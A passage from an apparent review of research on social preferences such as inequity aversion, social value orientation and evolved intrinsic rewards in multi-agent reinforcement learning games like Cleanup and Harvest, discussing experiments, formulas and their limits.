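Guilt, by contrast, wasted nothing but worked only when most of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues explain this with a short-run model of a large group, in which a defector earns d per step and a cooperator earns a smaller amount, c. If a share x of the group cooperates, a guilty defector earns d − c more than each cooperator, so guilt of weight B lowers its payoff to d − Bx(d − c). Cooperation becomes the better choice once Bx exceeds 1, so more than half the group must already be cooperating if B is 2, and more than four-fifths if B is 1.25. A guilty agent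 surrounded by defectors isn't ahead of anyone, so guilt gives it no reason to cooperate. Hughes and colleagues therefore call their guilty agents "quite exploitable".

Each game also suits a different penalty because of what the agents can easily learn. In Cleanup, a guilty agent quickly learns that cleaning lets others eat and so reduces its penalty, while fining an agent that won't clean does little to make cleaning attractive. In Harvest, an agent that keeps away from the one with the beam also leaves the nearby apples alone, as cooperation requires. Guilt works poorly there because the penalty fluctuates as the arrangement of the apples changes.

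To find out why the penalties helped, Hughes and colleagues delayed them, so that agents lost reward for being ahead or behind only some time after the behaviour that had caused the gap. Guilt then no longer helped in Cleanup, and envious agents no longer policed effectively in Harvest. A selfish agent struggles to connect the apple it takes now with an empty orchard hundreds of steps later, whereas a prompt penalty lowers its reward soon after the harmful act. Much of the benefit therefore came from making a distant consequence easier to learn.

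### The apples games

Take apples, the game in which envious agents destroyed a richer player's apples, is one of three small games that Hughes and colleagues modelled on the dictator game. In the dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum of money to give an anonymous stranger. A selfish person would give nothing, but most people give between 10% and 50%.

In the other two games, the button lets a player be generous. In Dictate apples, one player starts with all the apples and can send whatever it hasn't eaten to the other player's room. In Give apples, the player with twice as many apples can add more to the other room without losing any of its own.

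The selfish agents had no reason to press either button and behaved accordingly. Guilty agents pressed significantly more often in both games, even though pressing in the Dictate game could only lower their own material payoff.

The envious agents behave as they do in Take apples because the formula puts a negative weight on a richer player's reward. The Dictate result doesn't fully match human behaviour, because Fehr and Schmidt's formula can't explain someone who gives away a fifth of the apples. If two players divide 10 apples and the dictator keeps x, where x is at least 5, the dictator's utility is x − β(2x − 10). This rises with x when β is below 1/2 and falls when β is above 1/2, so the formula predicts that a person will either keep everything or split equally.

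### Inequity aversion in other settings

Later researchers have had less success with the same penalties. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) retrained inequity-averse agents with a different learning algorithm, to compare them with agents that have to cooperate without seeing each other's rewards. In Cleanup, groups with a strong guilt penalty harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs. An agent that has just eaten appears far ahead of one that is cleaning, although the cleaner will have apples soon, and the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to eat nothing. The researchers therefore had to settle on a weak penalty, and they ran each final setting eight times.

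In a version of Harvest with seven players, the inequity-averse groups averaged a collective return of about −1,935. Apples only add reward in this game, so the losses must come from the beam. Mohamed and colleagues explain that an agent averse to being behind has a reason to fire at anyone who is ahead, and that in a larger group there are more agents it can be behind. In the earlier Harvest experiment, a single envious agent had four selfish targets who could learn to avoid it, whereas here every agent has the preference and is both a punisher and a target.

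Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, also found no benefit from inequity aversion in a two-player Harvest. Inequity-averse pairs earned a combined reward worth 0.43 apples per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish pairs. The comparison used one random seed per method, so the difference may be noise.

The penalties also rest on the assumption that agents who behave equally well will earn equal amounts. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) tested inequity aversion in a ten-player Harvest where this assumption is false, because an apple was worth 0.5 to five agents and 1.5 to the other five. The beam in this version removes its target from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents fell so far behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward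 agents collected the remaining apples.

Among agents with an SVO, low-reward and high-reward agents fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues take this as evidence that the low-reward agents were aiming at them. Hitting a richer agent narrows the reward gap, so a preference intended to promote fairness gave poorer agents a reason to attack cooperators. However, low-reward agents were also the more aggressive type when agents had no social preference, so the SVO isn't the only possible reason for aggression in this game.

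Demir and colleagues reduced the problem by rescaling each agent's smoothed record to its own range, with 0 as its lowest value so far in the episode and 1 as its highest. An agent that earns half as much for the same behaviour then looks equally successful. They also limited comparisons to information from agents within view and, in some games, gave more influential agents a larger social weight. With these changes, the gap in time spent out of the game disappeared and the agents sustained the orchard better.

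### A target for dividing reward

In the SVO experiments of McKee and colleagues, an agent doesn't compare itself with each of the others. It compares its own reward, rᵢ, with the average of theirs, r̄, and expresses the result as a reward angle:

θ = arctan(r̄/rᵢ).

Its utility is its own reward minus a penalty for missing its target angle,

U = rᵢ − w·|θ_target − θ|,

where w sets how much the target matters. A selfish agent has a target of 0°, an agent that wants an even split has 45°, and one that wants everything to go to others has 90°. McKee and colleagues smooth the rewards in the same way as Hughes and colleagues.

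With the same rewards as before, an agent with a reward of 2 compares it with the others' average of (4 + 4 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25, so the observed angle is arctan(1.125), or about 48°. With w = 0.2 and angles in radians, an agent with a 45° target loses only about 0.01, and one with a 90° target loses about 0.15. Inequity aversion gave a penalty of more than 5 here because it counted each of the two richer agents separately, whereas SVO uses the average, in which the two poorer agents' low rewards nearly offset the richer agents' high ones.

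The angle also doesn't change if everyone's reward doubles. An agent can meet a 90° target by earning nothing, whether the others earn one apple each or a hundred. A 90° agent in this design is therefore altruistic in a narrow sense. The penalty favors outcomes in which others receive nearly all the reward, but it doesn't directly encourage the agent to increase the amount they receive.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew groups of five for each episode. In each game they ran four uniform populations at 0°, four at 45° and four at 90°. They also ran 80 mixed populations, drawing each agent's target from normal distributions with means from 15° to 75° and standard deviations between about 6° and 11°. The table gives the average collective return and an equality score, which is 0 if one agent receives everything and 1 if all receive the same.

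| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 | 0.91 | 318.5 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1167.9 | 0.76 | 1938.5 | 0.87 |

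In Cleanup, mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists, but in HarvestPatch the uniform altruists earned about a third more. Reward was divided very unevenly among the uniform altruists, with equality scores of 0.29 and 0.41. Some agents had to eat the apples for the group to earn any reward, so a few altruists specialised in eating, against their own preference, while most did the work and earned little.

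Collective return does not show this split, so McKee and colleagues also compared median returns. Mixed populations had the higher median in both games, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. The researchers conclude that varied preferences help agents learn more general policies and keep them from specializing.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, though, because a mixed population with a mean of 75° differs from a uniform population at 90° in average preference as well as spread, and McKee and colleagues ran no uniform population at 75°. At 45°, where both kinds exist, the mixed populations earned only slightly more. The difference was 98 in HarvestPatch, where the standard deviation across the mixed populations was 236, and 5 in Cleanup. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread went with a higher median in HarvestPatch when the average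 angle was high, but the corresponding effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant. Agents' remaining interest in their own apples may partly explain the better Cleanup results, even without any diversity.

Within a population, the preference changed behaviour in the expected direction. McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each game over 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which spread the harvesting across patches. In Cleanup, agents with higher angles cleaned more and went to the river while apples were still in view. Overall, agents acted somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied, so an agent's target does not reliably predict exactly how it will divide reward.

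All of these targets lay between 0° and 90°, so the experiment did not test competitive agents. The arctangent formula would also have been a poor way to test them. As Demir and colleagues point out, an agent with a reward of 2 facing an average of −2 has the same angle, −45°, as an agent with −2 facing an average of 2. An agent with that target could therefore meet it equally well by winning or by losing. This problem could arise often, because fines make negative rewards common.

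### Adding a competitive agent

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a formula without this problem and included a competitive agent. The agent's subjective reward is

rᵢ cos θ + r̄ sin θ,

so it has no target split to reach. Relative to its own reward, it gives the others' average reward a weight of tan θ. The angles in their two-player games were −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, which correspond to weights of about −0.27, 0, 1.7 and 3.7. The agents collected resources that stood for cooperation or defection, then met and received payoffs according to what each had collected.

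The researchers used the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken. In Stag Hunt, a selfish player does best by matching its partner's choice, and in Chicken by making the opposite choice. In all three games, agents with higher angles collected a larger share of cooperative resources. Selfish agents trained in the same way ended up playing much alike.

Madhushani and colleagues then trained a new, selfish agent against this fixed set of partners. In Stag Hunt, the agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In Chicken, it learned to defect against cooperators and tended to cooperate with defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, it defected against everybody. The Stag Hunt agent looks like a reciprocator, but it had no social preference and was only choosing the more profitable response to each partner.

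The prisoner's dilemma result follows from the reward weights. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent earns more weighted reward by cooperating with a defector when its angle exceeds 14°, and by cooperating with a cooperator when its angle exceeds 34°. The 60° and 75° agents exceed both thresholds, while the 0° and −15° agents exceed neither. Within a single interaction, then, none of them could gain by making its choice depend on its partner's, and in training they learned unconditional strategies. A selfish newcomer could therefore exploit the cooperators without consequences. In this game, altruistic partners alone don't teach a selfish learner to reciprocate, but a partner that punished defection might.

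A five-player mushroom game gave the competitive agent a way to harm others. Red mushrooms reward whoever eats them, green ones reward everyone, and blue ones reward everyone except the eater. Eating an orange mushroom, which Madhushani and colleagues call the spiteful mushroom, takes 0.1 reward from the eater, immobilizes it for 15 steps, and destroys each red mushroom with a probability of 0.25. Agents with high angles ate more green and blue mushrooms, while those with low or negative angles ate the red ones and some of the orange ones.

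Eating an orange mushroom can be worthwhile for the −15° agent. Destroying a red mushroom that another player would have eaten lowers the others' average by 1/4, which is worth about 0.067 to the agent. If there are about six such red mushrooms, the agent makes up for the 0.1 it loses by eating the orange one, ignoring the lost time and any red mushrooms it might have eaten itself. The same choice would be a mistake for a selfish agent. The paper describes the eaters as having low or negative angles, so some of them may have been agents that had learned badly. Madhushani and colleagues included only one competitive agent in each population and trained three populations per game, so there is still little evidence about agents that are given a spiteful preference.

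### Combining altruism with fairness

Altruism increases the effort agents put into a shared resource, but it can leave some of them with nothing. Mohamed and colleagues observed this in Cleanup when they added a multiple of the others' average reward to each agent's own. Groups of five earned about 1,530 per episode, more than with any other method they compared. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing.

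The same division appeared in Escape Room, a short game in which at least three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, before anyone can leave and earn 10. Selfish agents never pulled it. Some groups with a preference for others' reward reached the best possible total of 17, but the same agents pulled the lever in every episode.

Wei and colleagues tried to prevent this by building altruism and fairness into a single utility. With two agents it is

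u = (s·Rₒwn^ρ + (1 − s)·Rₒther^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Rₒwn and Rₒther are the rewards that each agent goes on to earn, s is the weight on the agent's own, and ρ controls fairness. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum. Lower values make the agent care more about whoever has less. In Cleanup they used s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. If such an agent could divide 10 apples, it would keep about 2.6. With the same s and ρ = 1, it would keep none.

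In one experiment, pairs of agents trained in a hard version of Cleanup, in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. Pairs with the combined preference earned 0.31 per step, compared with 0.14 for inequity-averse pairs and 0.12 for selfish pairs. Pairs in which each agent received the average of both rewards earned 0.18. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs with the combined preference and in two of ten with inequity aversion. In every selfish pair and every pair that shared reward equally, one agent cleaned and the other ate. The advantage was smaller in the ordinary version, where both agents cleaned in six runs with the combined preference and in three with inequity aversion.

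Changing one parameter at a time separated the effects of altruism and fairness. A lower s made the agents clean more, but when it was very low, both rewards and work became extremely uneven, as they did among McKee and colleagues' uniformly altruistic agents. A lower ρ left total cleaning about the same but divided it more evenly. In Harvest, altruism helped and fairness made little difference, perhaps because the agents there already earned similar amounts. Agents with the combined preference punished little in either game, so they cooperated without any means of holding free-riders to account.

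Some of the improvement over inequity aversion may come from the fact that Wei and colleagues' agents consider future reward, while inequity-averse agents consider what everybody has already earned. An agent that looks ahead can take account of the apples a cleaner will eat later. Inequity-averse agents lack this information when strong guilt stops them from eating.

### Effects without origins

When researchers put a preference into the reward, they know what the agent is trained to value, so a difference from an otherwise identical selfish agent shows what the added term does. The effect may not come from the term's social content, however, because the term can change the size and timing of the reward as well as whose reward counts. Mohamed and colleagues included a control that added only a multiple of the agent's own smoothed reward. In their version of Harvest, this control scored highest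 on a measure that combines total reward with how evenly the agents share it. Without the control, researchers could have mistaken the improvement over ordinary selfish agents for an effect of a social preference.

The experiments are even less informative about how a preference might arise. Hughes and colleagues searched for the envy and guilt weights that gave the strongest results, and McKee and colleagues chose w to maximise the collective return of altruistic populations. Selection among individuals, as evolutionary theory describes it, would instead favour preferences that earn more for the agents that have them. These criteria can conflict. An envious agent in Harvest loses reward each time it issues a fine, while all five agents benefit from the apples it saves. Hughes and colleagues report the group's total reward, apples eaten and sustainability, so their results don't show whether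 the envious agent earned more than the other four.

Selfish agents exploited agents with a social preference when researchers gave them the chance. Guilty agents in Cleanup needed most of their group to be guilty too, and the selfish newcomer in Madhushani and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma defected against every altruist it met. Neither preference would be likely to spread if agents were matched at random, could not tell whom they were facing, and reproduced according to their own material payoffs. Hughes and colleagues left open whether evolution could produce inequity aversion in learning agents. Answering that question requires letting the weights themselves change, as Wang and colleagues do by evolving the networks that generate the added reward.

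## Experiments in which the preference itself is selected

To test whether a social preference would arise without an experimenter choosing it, researchers can use the two timescales of the indirect evolutionary approach, but with agents that learn by trial and error instead of starting at an equilibrium. Wang and colleagues did this with the games Cleanup and Harvest in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*.

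### A reward function that can evolve

Wang and colleagues built each agent from two neural networks. The policy network chooses the agent's actions. The reward network, which is far smaller, turns the recent earnings of all five players into an intrinsic reward, and the agent learns from the sum of this and its extrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward is

u = v₁·max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂·max(0, w₂·f + b₂),

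where f lists the five players' earnings, with the agent's own always first. Each w is a list of five weights, so 14 numbers define a preference. Depending on their values, an agent may like others' earnings, dislike them or ignore them.

In the main version, f contains a fading record of each player's extrinsic reward, much like the one Hughes and colleagues used for envy and guilt. Eating an apple adds 1 to a player's record, and this contribution fades to about half after 27 steps. A second version instead uses each player's own prediction of its future reward.

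Training works as follows.

1. The program draws five players from a population of 50 for an episode of 1,000 steps, with 500 such episodes running in parallel.
2. The policy networks learn from these episodes by gradient updates that increase extrinsic plus intrinsic reward.
3. The program keeps a slowly moving average of the apples each agent eats minus the fines it pays or incurs. This average is the agent's fitness, and intrinsic reward doesn't count towards it.
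4. After a warm-up of 4 million steps, or 4,000 episodes, fitter networks start to replace less fit ones. Copies of a reward network differ from the original by random changes of 0.1 in some of their numbers, while copies of a policy network keep what the original had learned.

An agent can therefore learn to enjoy watching others eat, but its reward network spreads only if that enjoyment leads to more apples.

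Wang and colleagues varied which agents played together and which reward network each one held. Random matching could group any five agents, while assortative matching ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped neighbours in the ranking. In Cleanup, the measure of cooperation was the number of steps an agent spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, it was how far the agent's return fell below the group's average. The Harvest measure is rough because an agent that picked apples badly or received many fines would also count as cooperative.

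In the individual setup, each agent had its own reward network, and selection depended on that agent's return. In the shared setup, the program drew one reward network for each episode and gave it to all five players. Selection among reward networks then depended on the group's total return, while selection among policy networks still depended on individual returns.

| Reward network | Matching | Cleanup | Harvest |
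|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | By cooperativeness | Same as the first row | Same as the first row |
| Individual | Random | No better than the first row | Moderately better |
| Individual | By cooperativeness | Very high | Very high |
| Shared by the group | Random | Very high | Very high |

In the last two rows, groups did about as well as groups with hand-built inequity aversion. The 400 in the first row is what a group gets in Harvest when everyone picks as fast as possible and ruins the orchard.

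### Why individual networks stayed selfish

The third row agrees with the theory, which predicts selfishness when preferences are hidden and matching is random. Suppose a mutation makes an agent enjoy others' earnings, so it cleans the water instead of eating 10 apples. Each of the five players, including the cleaner, gains 4 apples from the cleaner water. The cleaner ends up 6 apples worse off and its four partners each end up 4 better off, so selection removes the mutation.

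In the fourth row, which adds assortment, an agent that cleans meets others that clean, so the same mutation raises its fitness. Assortment had no effect without a reward network, probably because learning within an episode gives an agent no credit for the better partners it will meet in the next one. Evolution can give that credit, since fitness covers many episodes, but only by acting on something that makes cleaning attractive from moment to moment.

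Harvest is a partial exception to the prediction, because even individual networks under random matching improved on the baseline. This improvement may not reflect concern for others. The reward network's input includes the agent's own record as well as the others', and the agent's own record alone may be enough to help, as it was in Mohamed and colleagues' control. Wang and colleagues suggest that evolved rewards help partly by making the distant consequences of selfish acts easier to learn. They did not test a network that received only its own agent's earnings, which would have separated this effect from concern for others.

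They also published the evolved weights only for shared networks. Their description of the individual networks as selfish is an inference from behaviour, and those networks could also have contained some spite. In Harvest, agents with individual networks fined each other more than agents with the main version of the shared network. In a population of 50, an agent can gain slightly relative to the others by harming one of them. A fine takes 1 from its user's reward and 50 from its target's, which lowers the average of the other 49 agents by about 1.02. The user gains 0.02 on that average, and in a population of 51 or more it would gain nothing. This advantage is probably too small to explain the fines, which may instead have kept rivals away from apples. Inspecting the weights that individual networks put on others' rewards would help show whether the networks were spiteful.

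### What the shared networks came to value

The shared networks evolved differently in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two outer weights, v₁ and v₂, ended close to zero, so the network's output depended almost entirely on a single term. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that a simple preference was enough, in which agents find other players' rewards rewarding. An agent with this preference has a reason to clean even if it never reaches the orchard itself.

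In Harvest, both outer weights became large, with opposite signs, and the constants b₁ and b₂ showed a similar pattern. As a made-up example, let F be the group's recent earnings, and suppose that the first term adds F while the second subtracts 2(F − 10) once F exceeds 10. The intrinsic reward then rises with the group's earnings up to 10, falls beyond that and reaches zero at 20, so an agent is rewarded most when the group eats at a moderate rate. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that Harvest needed a more complex reward to stop agents from overexploiting the apples.

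The result differs from the envy and guilt penalties that Hughes and colleagues built by hand, which depend on gaps between players. The inner weights of the evolved networks were positive but otherwise arbitrary. Wang and colleagues attribute this to random matching, because the other four players changed every episode and there was little selection pressure to treat one position in the list differently from another. The agent's own position never changed, though, so the network could have learned a form of inequity aversion by comparing the agent with the other players, but this doesn't seem to have been necessary.

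The version based on predicted future reward did worse and was less stable, although it still beat the baseline when the agents shared a network. Its inputs are useless until the agents have learned to predict their own rewards, whereas a record of past rewards is accurate from the first episode. In Harvest, the predictive version also led to more fines and less equal returns. The researchers got very high returns from this version by letting learning signals pass from one agent into another's predictions, but the agents were then no longer learning separately.

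It is unclear how repeatable the evolved preferences are. The error bands show variation among agents within a population. Those agents descend from one another and play together, so their agreement is weak evidence that a second population would evolve the same weights.

### Rewards were visible, preferences were not

No agent in these conditions had access to another agent's reward network, so the effect of visible preferences was not tested. The reward networks received every player's earnings without noise. The policy network received only the view around the agent, its last action, and its own most recent extrinsic and intrinsic rewards.

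An agent therefore couldn't treat an altruist differently from a selfish player until the two behaved differently, so the theory's indirect effect had little chance to operate. Assortative matching used a signal of cooperativeness, but the program, not the agents, read the signal and chose the groups.

The shared condition is slightly less clear because the five players always had the same preference, so a policy could in principle have learned to use its own intrinsic reward as a guide to what the others wanted. Wang and colleagues didn't look for this, and their results can be explained without it.

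A small change to their design would be enough to test the effect of visibility. With individual networks and random matching, each policy could receive the 14 numbers that define each partner's preference, 56 extra inputs in total. If cooperation evolved with those inputs and not without them, visibility would be the cause. Wang and colleagues instead propose steps such as limiting what agents know of others' rewards, adding noise to it, and even allowing deception.

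### Selecting what each outcome feels like

Dridi and Akçay (2018), in *Learning to Cooperate*, studied the same question in a game small enough to analyse. Their players learn in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, with b greater than c. Each player gets b − c if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. Players meet at random in a large population and keep the same partner for life.

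Evolution acts on four numbers that set how rewarding a player finds each outcome: both cooperate, only the player cooperates, only the partner cooperates, or both defect. Players learn from these rewards, but how many offspring they leave depends on their material payoffs. Each player sees what its partner did in every round but not what its partner finds rewarding.

Each player learns by keeping one running score for cooperating and another for defecting. After each round, it multiplies the reward it felt by a learning rate that shrinks over time and adds the result to the score of the action it took. It is then more likely to choose the action with the higher score. The player doesn't remember its partner's last move, so it can't follow tit-for-tat. The outcome still depends on the partner, because a pair can settle into an outcome only if both players find it rewarding.

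Dridi and Akçay first compared four types.

| Type | Outcomes it finds rewarding |
|---|---|
| Realistic | Those that pay it materially: mutual cooperation, and defecting on a cooperator |
| Other-regard | Those in which it cooperates, whatever the partner does |
| Selfish | Those in which it defects, whatever the partner does |
| Manipulator | Those in which its partner cooperates |

A player whose subjective reward equals its material payoff is a Realistic player, though most researchers would call it selfish. The Selfish type instead values defection for its own sake and dislikes mutual cooperation despite its material payoff.

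Realistic players always invade a population of Selfish ones. Against a Selfish partner they learn to defect, so they earn 0, the same as the residents. When two Realistic players meet, they settle into mutual cooperation with some probability q and earn q(b − c) on average. This resembles the secret handshake, except that the players discover each other's type by playing and don't need to observe each other's preferences.

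Other-regarding players lose to every other type in pairwise competition because they keep cooperating with partners that exploit them. They can survive alongside Realistic players, but only if their generosity leads Realistic partners to cooperate more often than those partners do with each other. For example, suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, and that two Realistic players settle on cooperation half the time and so average 1. An Other-regarding player paired with a Realistic one earns 2 if the pair settles on cooperation and −1 if the partner learns to exploit it, so it averages more than 1 only if the pair cooperates more than two-thirds of the time.

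When Dridi and Akçay let all four reward values evolve, in simulations with 2,000 players and 150 rounds, no single preference took over. At low ratios of benefit to cost, the population spent most time with a type that found every outcome rewarding except cooperating with a defector. As the ratio rose, types that valued mutual cooperation became more common, and so did cooperation. The type that favored defection persisted at every ratio, for about 15–20% of the time, and was the most common single type at high ratios.

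Shortening the relationship to 50 rounds changed little, but with only 10 rounds the taste for defection was the most common type at every ratio. In ten rounds, a conditional cooperator loses too much while discovering that its partner defects. A player that could see its partner's preference would avoid these losses, so being able to see preferences should help cooperation most in short relationships.

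On average, the evolved players found mutual defection the most rewarding outcome, although it gives only the third-best material payoff. Selection favoured rewards that helped players learn useful habits quickly, even when those rewards misrepresented the payoffs. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from these rewards that the players wished each other harm.

### A negative weight that is not quite spite

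In a second set of simulations, Dridi and Akçay restricted the rewards to a formula with three evolving weights, each between −1 and 1. A player's reward was its own payoff, plus α times its partner's payoff, plus γ times the absolute gap between them, plus β times a product that is large only when both do well. A positive α means altruism, a negative α means a competitive preference, and a negative γ means inequity aversion. A positive β is a form of altruism that grows with the player's own success.

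At low ratios of benefit to cost, α and γ evolved to be negative and β stayed near zero. The players disliked their partners' success and disliked inequality. Above a threshold ratio, β jumped to about 0.5, while α and γ moved closer to zero but remained negative.

A negative α may be useful because it makes a player learn faster to stop cooperating with a defector. With b = 2, c = 1 and the other two weights at zero, setting α to −0.5 lowers the reward from mutual cooperation from 1 to 0.5 and the reward from being exploited from −1 to −2, and raises the reward from exploiting from 2 to 2.5. No reward changes sign, so the player still finds mutual cooperation rewarding. A negative α looks like the spite that theory predicts in some games with visible preferences, but these preferences were hidden. The players also could not have shown spite in their behaviour, because defecting always saves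 c in the round in which it happens.

The altruism at high ratios made mutual defection rarer but didn't make mutual cooperation more common. Many pairs settled into one player cooperating while the other defected, because both had come to find every outcome rewarding. A population can evolve a concern for others and still divide the gains very unevenly. Gains were also uneven in Cleanup when researchers wrote strong altruism into the reward.

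These results also depend on the learning rule. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and one player always cooperates while the other cooperates 90% of the time. In an average round, the second player adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to its score for cooperating and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 to its score for defecting, before the learning rate is applied. Cooperation's lead therefore grows, even though each defection yields a higher reward. An agent that compared the average reward of the two actions would learn to defect. Most deep reinforcement learning agents make some such comparison, so they would probably stop cooperating in these pairs.

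### Selecting the rule for learning

A learner's objective can also change during learning. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy and colleagues let two learning rules compete. A player's strategy sets its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. At each learning step, a player considers a small change to its strategy. A selfish learner accepts the change if doing so raises its own payoff against the partner's current strategy.

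Under the rival rule, fairness-mediated team learning, a learner accepts changes that increase the sum of the two payoffs when the payoffs are nearly equal, and changes that narrow the gap between them when they are not. The learner tries to increase the sum with probability exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the gap and σ is the learner's tolerance of inequality. With σ = 0.1, as in the main simulations, this probability is 61% for a gap of 0.1 and about 1% for a gap of 0.3.

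In a prisoner's dilemma with b = 2 and c = 1, two selfish learners reached mutual cooperation in only about 6% of runs. When a team learner replaced one of them, most pairs cooperated. If both start by defecting, their payoffs are equal, so the team learner tries to raise the sum of their payoffs and begins to cooperate occasionally. When it falls behind, it concentrates on fairness, so it comes to cooperate mainly when its partner does. Cooperation eventually becomes the selfish partner's most profitable reply, and the partner learns to cooperate.

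The preference needs both the sum of payoffs and fairness. A learner that optimized only the sum learned to cooperate unconditionally while its partner defected, and one that optimized only fairness got equal but low payoffs. A learner that combined fairness with self-interest did about as well as one with self-interest alone.

McAvoy and colleagues then matched players at random and let the rules spread according to their users' payoffs. The outcome depended on how long players learned before selection. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won. Between roughly 20 and 60 steps, either rule could win if it was common enough at the start, and beyond about 60 the team rule took over even from a starting share of one in a thousand. A selfish learner never earned less than the team learner it was paired with, but selfish learning could still die out because selfish learners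 mostly met each other and earned close to nothing, while the rare team learners drew cooperation from almost everyone they met.

The same arithmetic lets altruism spread in Bester and Güth's game, but here preferences aren't visible. The partner doesn't know which learning rule it faces, but it responds to the behaviour that the rule produces, and the indirect effect works through its learning. Because this takes time, a short learning period favours selfishness. A team learner does, however, need to know how its partner is faring, so that it can tell whether a change in its strategy would raise the joint payoff or narrow the gap between their payoffs.

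Team learning did not always displace selfish learning, which could persist in games where selfish learners already reached efficient outcomes but shared the gains unequally. One such game is a version of the snowdrift game in which each player would rather cooperate alone than have both defect, and taking turns gives the best joint result. Selection depended on average payoffs, regardless of how evenly a pair shared them, so a rule that only improved fairness had no advantage.

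The competition also included only two rules, and the researchers tuned σ in each game to benefit the team learner, although they report similar results with a single value of 0.25. It is not yet known whether team learning could resist a third rule designed to exploit it.

McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment that separates fairness from self-interest more sharply than most. People played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer program without being told what they were facing. In both of the main treatments, participants earned most by cooperating in every round. The generous program let the participant do at least as well as itself, while the extortionate program kept three times as much of the gain over mutual defection as it left to the participant. Cooperation began at 31.3% in both treatments, then rose to 85.4% against the generous program but ended at 33.3%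 against the extortionate one. In simulations, selfish learners cooperated with both programs, while team learners cooperated fully only with the generous one. The same test would work on a trained agent whose reciprocity might come from either fairness or self-interest.

In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) let learners' sensitivity to differences in their own payoff evolve. A very sensitive learner nearly always moves to the action that pays more, while a less sensitive one often fails to. Most of their games last a single round, and which level of sensitivity succeeds depends on the game. According to the University of Amsterdam's *When sloppy decisions are actually smart* (2026), somewhat noisy learners can sometimes do better in social situations. The learners put no weight on anyone else's payoff, so this success doesn't come from a social preference,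 but it suggests another source of behaviour that could pass for one. In a hawk–dove game, a learner that responds weakly to its own losses is hard to force to back down, and an observer might well take its persistence for spite or commitment.

Dridi and Akçay's players and the team learners' partners adapt to others without inferring what those others want. Agents that reason about each other could adapt sooner. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (2025) estimates how much such reasoning helps cooperation evolve.

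### Does selection on group return assume the answer?

The shared reward networks produced the most cooperative result without assortative matching, but that result is also the most open to the charge of circularity. If selection favors whatever raises the group's return, it is unsurprising that a preference for the group's return emerges.

Sharing the reward network matters more than adding up the returns. In the earlier example, an agent that cleans loses 10 apples and brings 4 to each of the five players. If all five share a reward network that makes them clean, each loses 10 and gains 20, so the network scores 50 on total return and 10 on its users' average return. Because each network always has five users, both measures rank the networks in the same order. Selection on individual success would therefore have favoured the same networks, provided that all five players still shared one.

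Sharing the reward network explains the outcome because it prevents selfish reward networks from meeting altruistic ones. In the theory's terms, assortment between preferences is complete, even though the policy networks are matched at random. Alger and Weibull's result for hidden preferences then predicts that players should choose as though everyone in their group would choose the same way. The experiment is consistent with that prediction, but it doesn't test whether altruism would survive an encounter with selfishness.

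Wang and colleagues defend the arrangement as a model of culture, in which a shared reward network could represent a norm that spreads when the groups following it prosper, whether or not particular members do. They also compare it to bacteria picking up genes from their surroundings. They acknowledge that it differs from standard group selection, in which individuals stay with their group, because their policy networks switch reward networks between episodes. As a model of norms, it leaves out enforcement, since the agents cannot refuse the reward network they receive, while people can break a norm or never adopt it.

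The experiment did not specify the networks' preferences in advance, and different ones evolved in Cleanup and Harvest. Policies still competed on their individual returns, so a policy that left the cleaning to others could have spread at the others' expense, but cooperation survived. The shared networks also show that evolution can replace hand-tuning the weights, with fewer assumptions about the form of the preference.

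The assortative condition is better evidence about the origin of social preferences, because each reward network's success there depends on a single agent. Its weakness is that the matchmaker uses the experimenters' definition of cooperation and agents cannot deceive it.

A graded version of the shared condition would avoid both problems. The program could give the same reward network to between one and all five players in a group, draw the others' networks at random, and select each network on the average return of its users. Apart from chance matches, the share of a user's partners with the same preference would rise from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter. If the theory also holds for learning agents, concern for others should grow with that share. The share at which groups begin to keep the water clean would show how much assortment is needed for altruism when players cannot see each other's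 preferences.

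## Experiments that vary what agents know of each other's incentives

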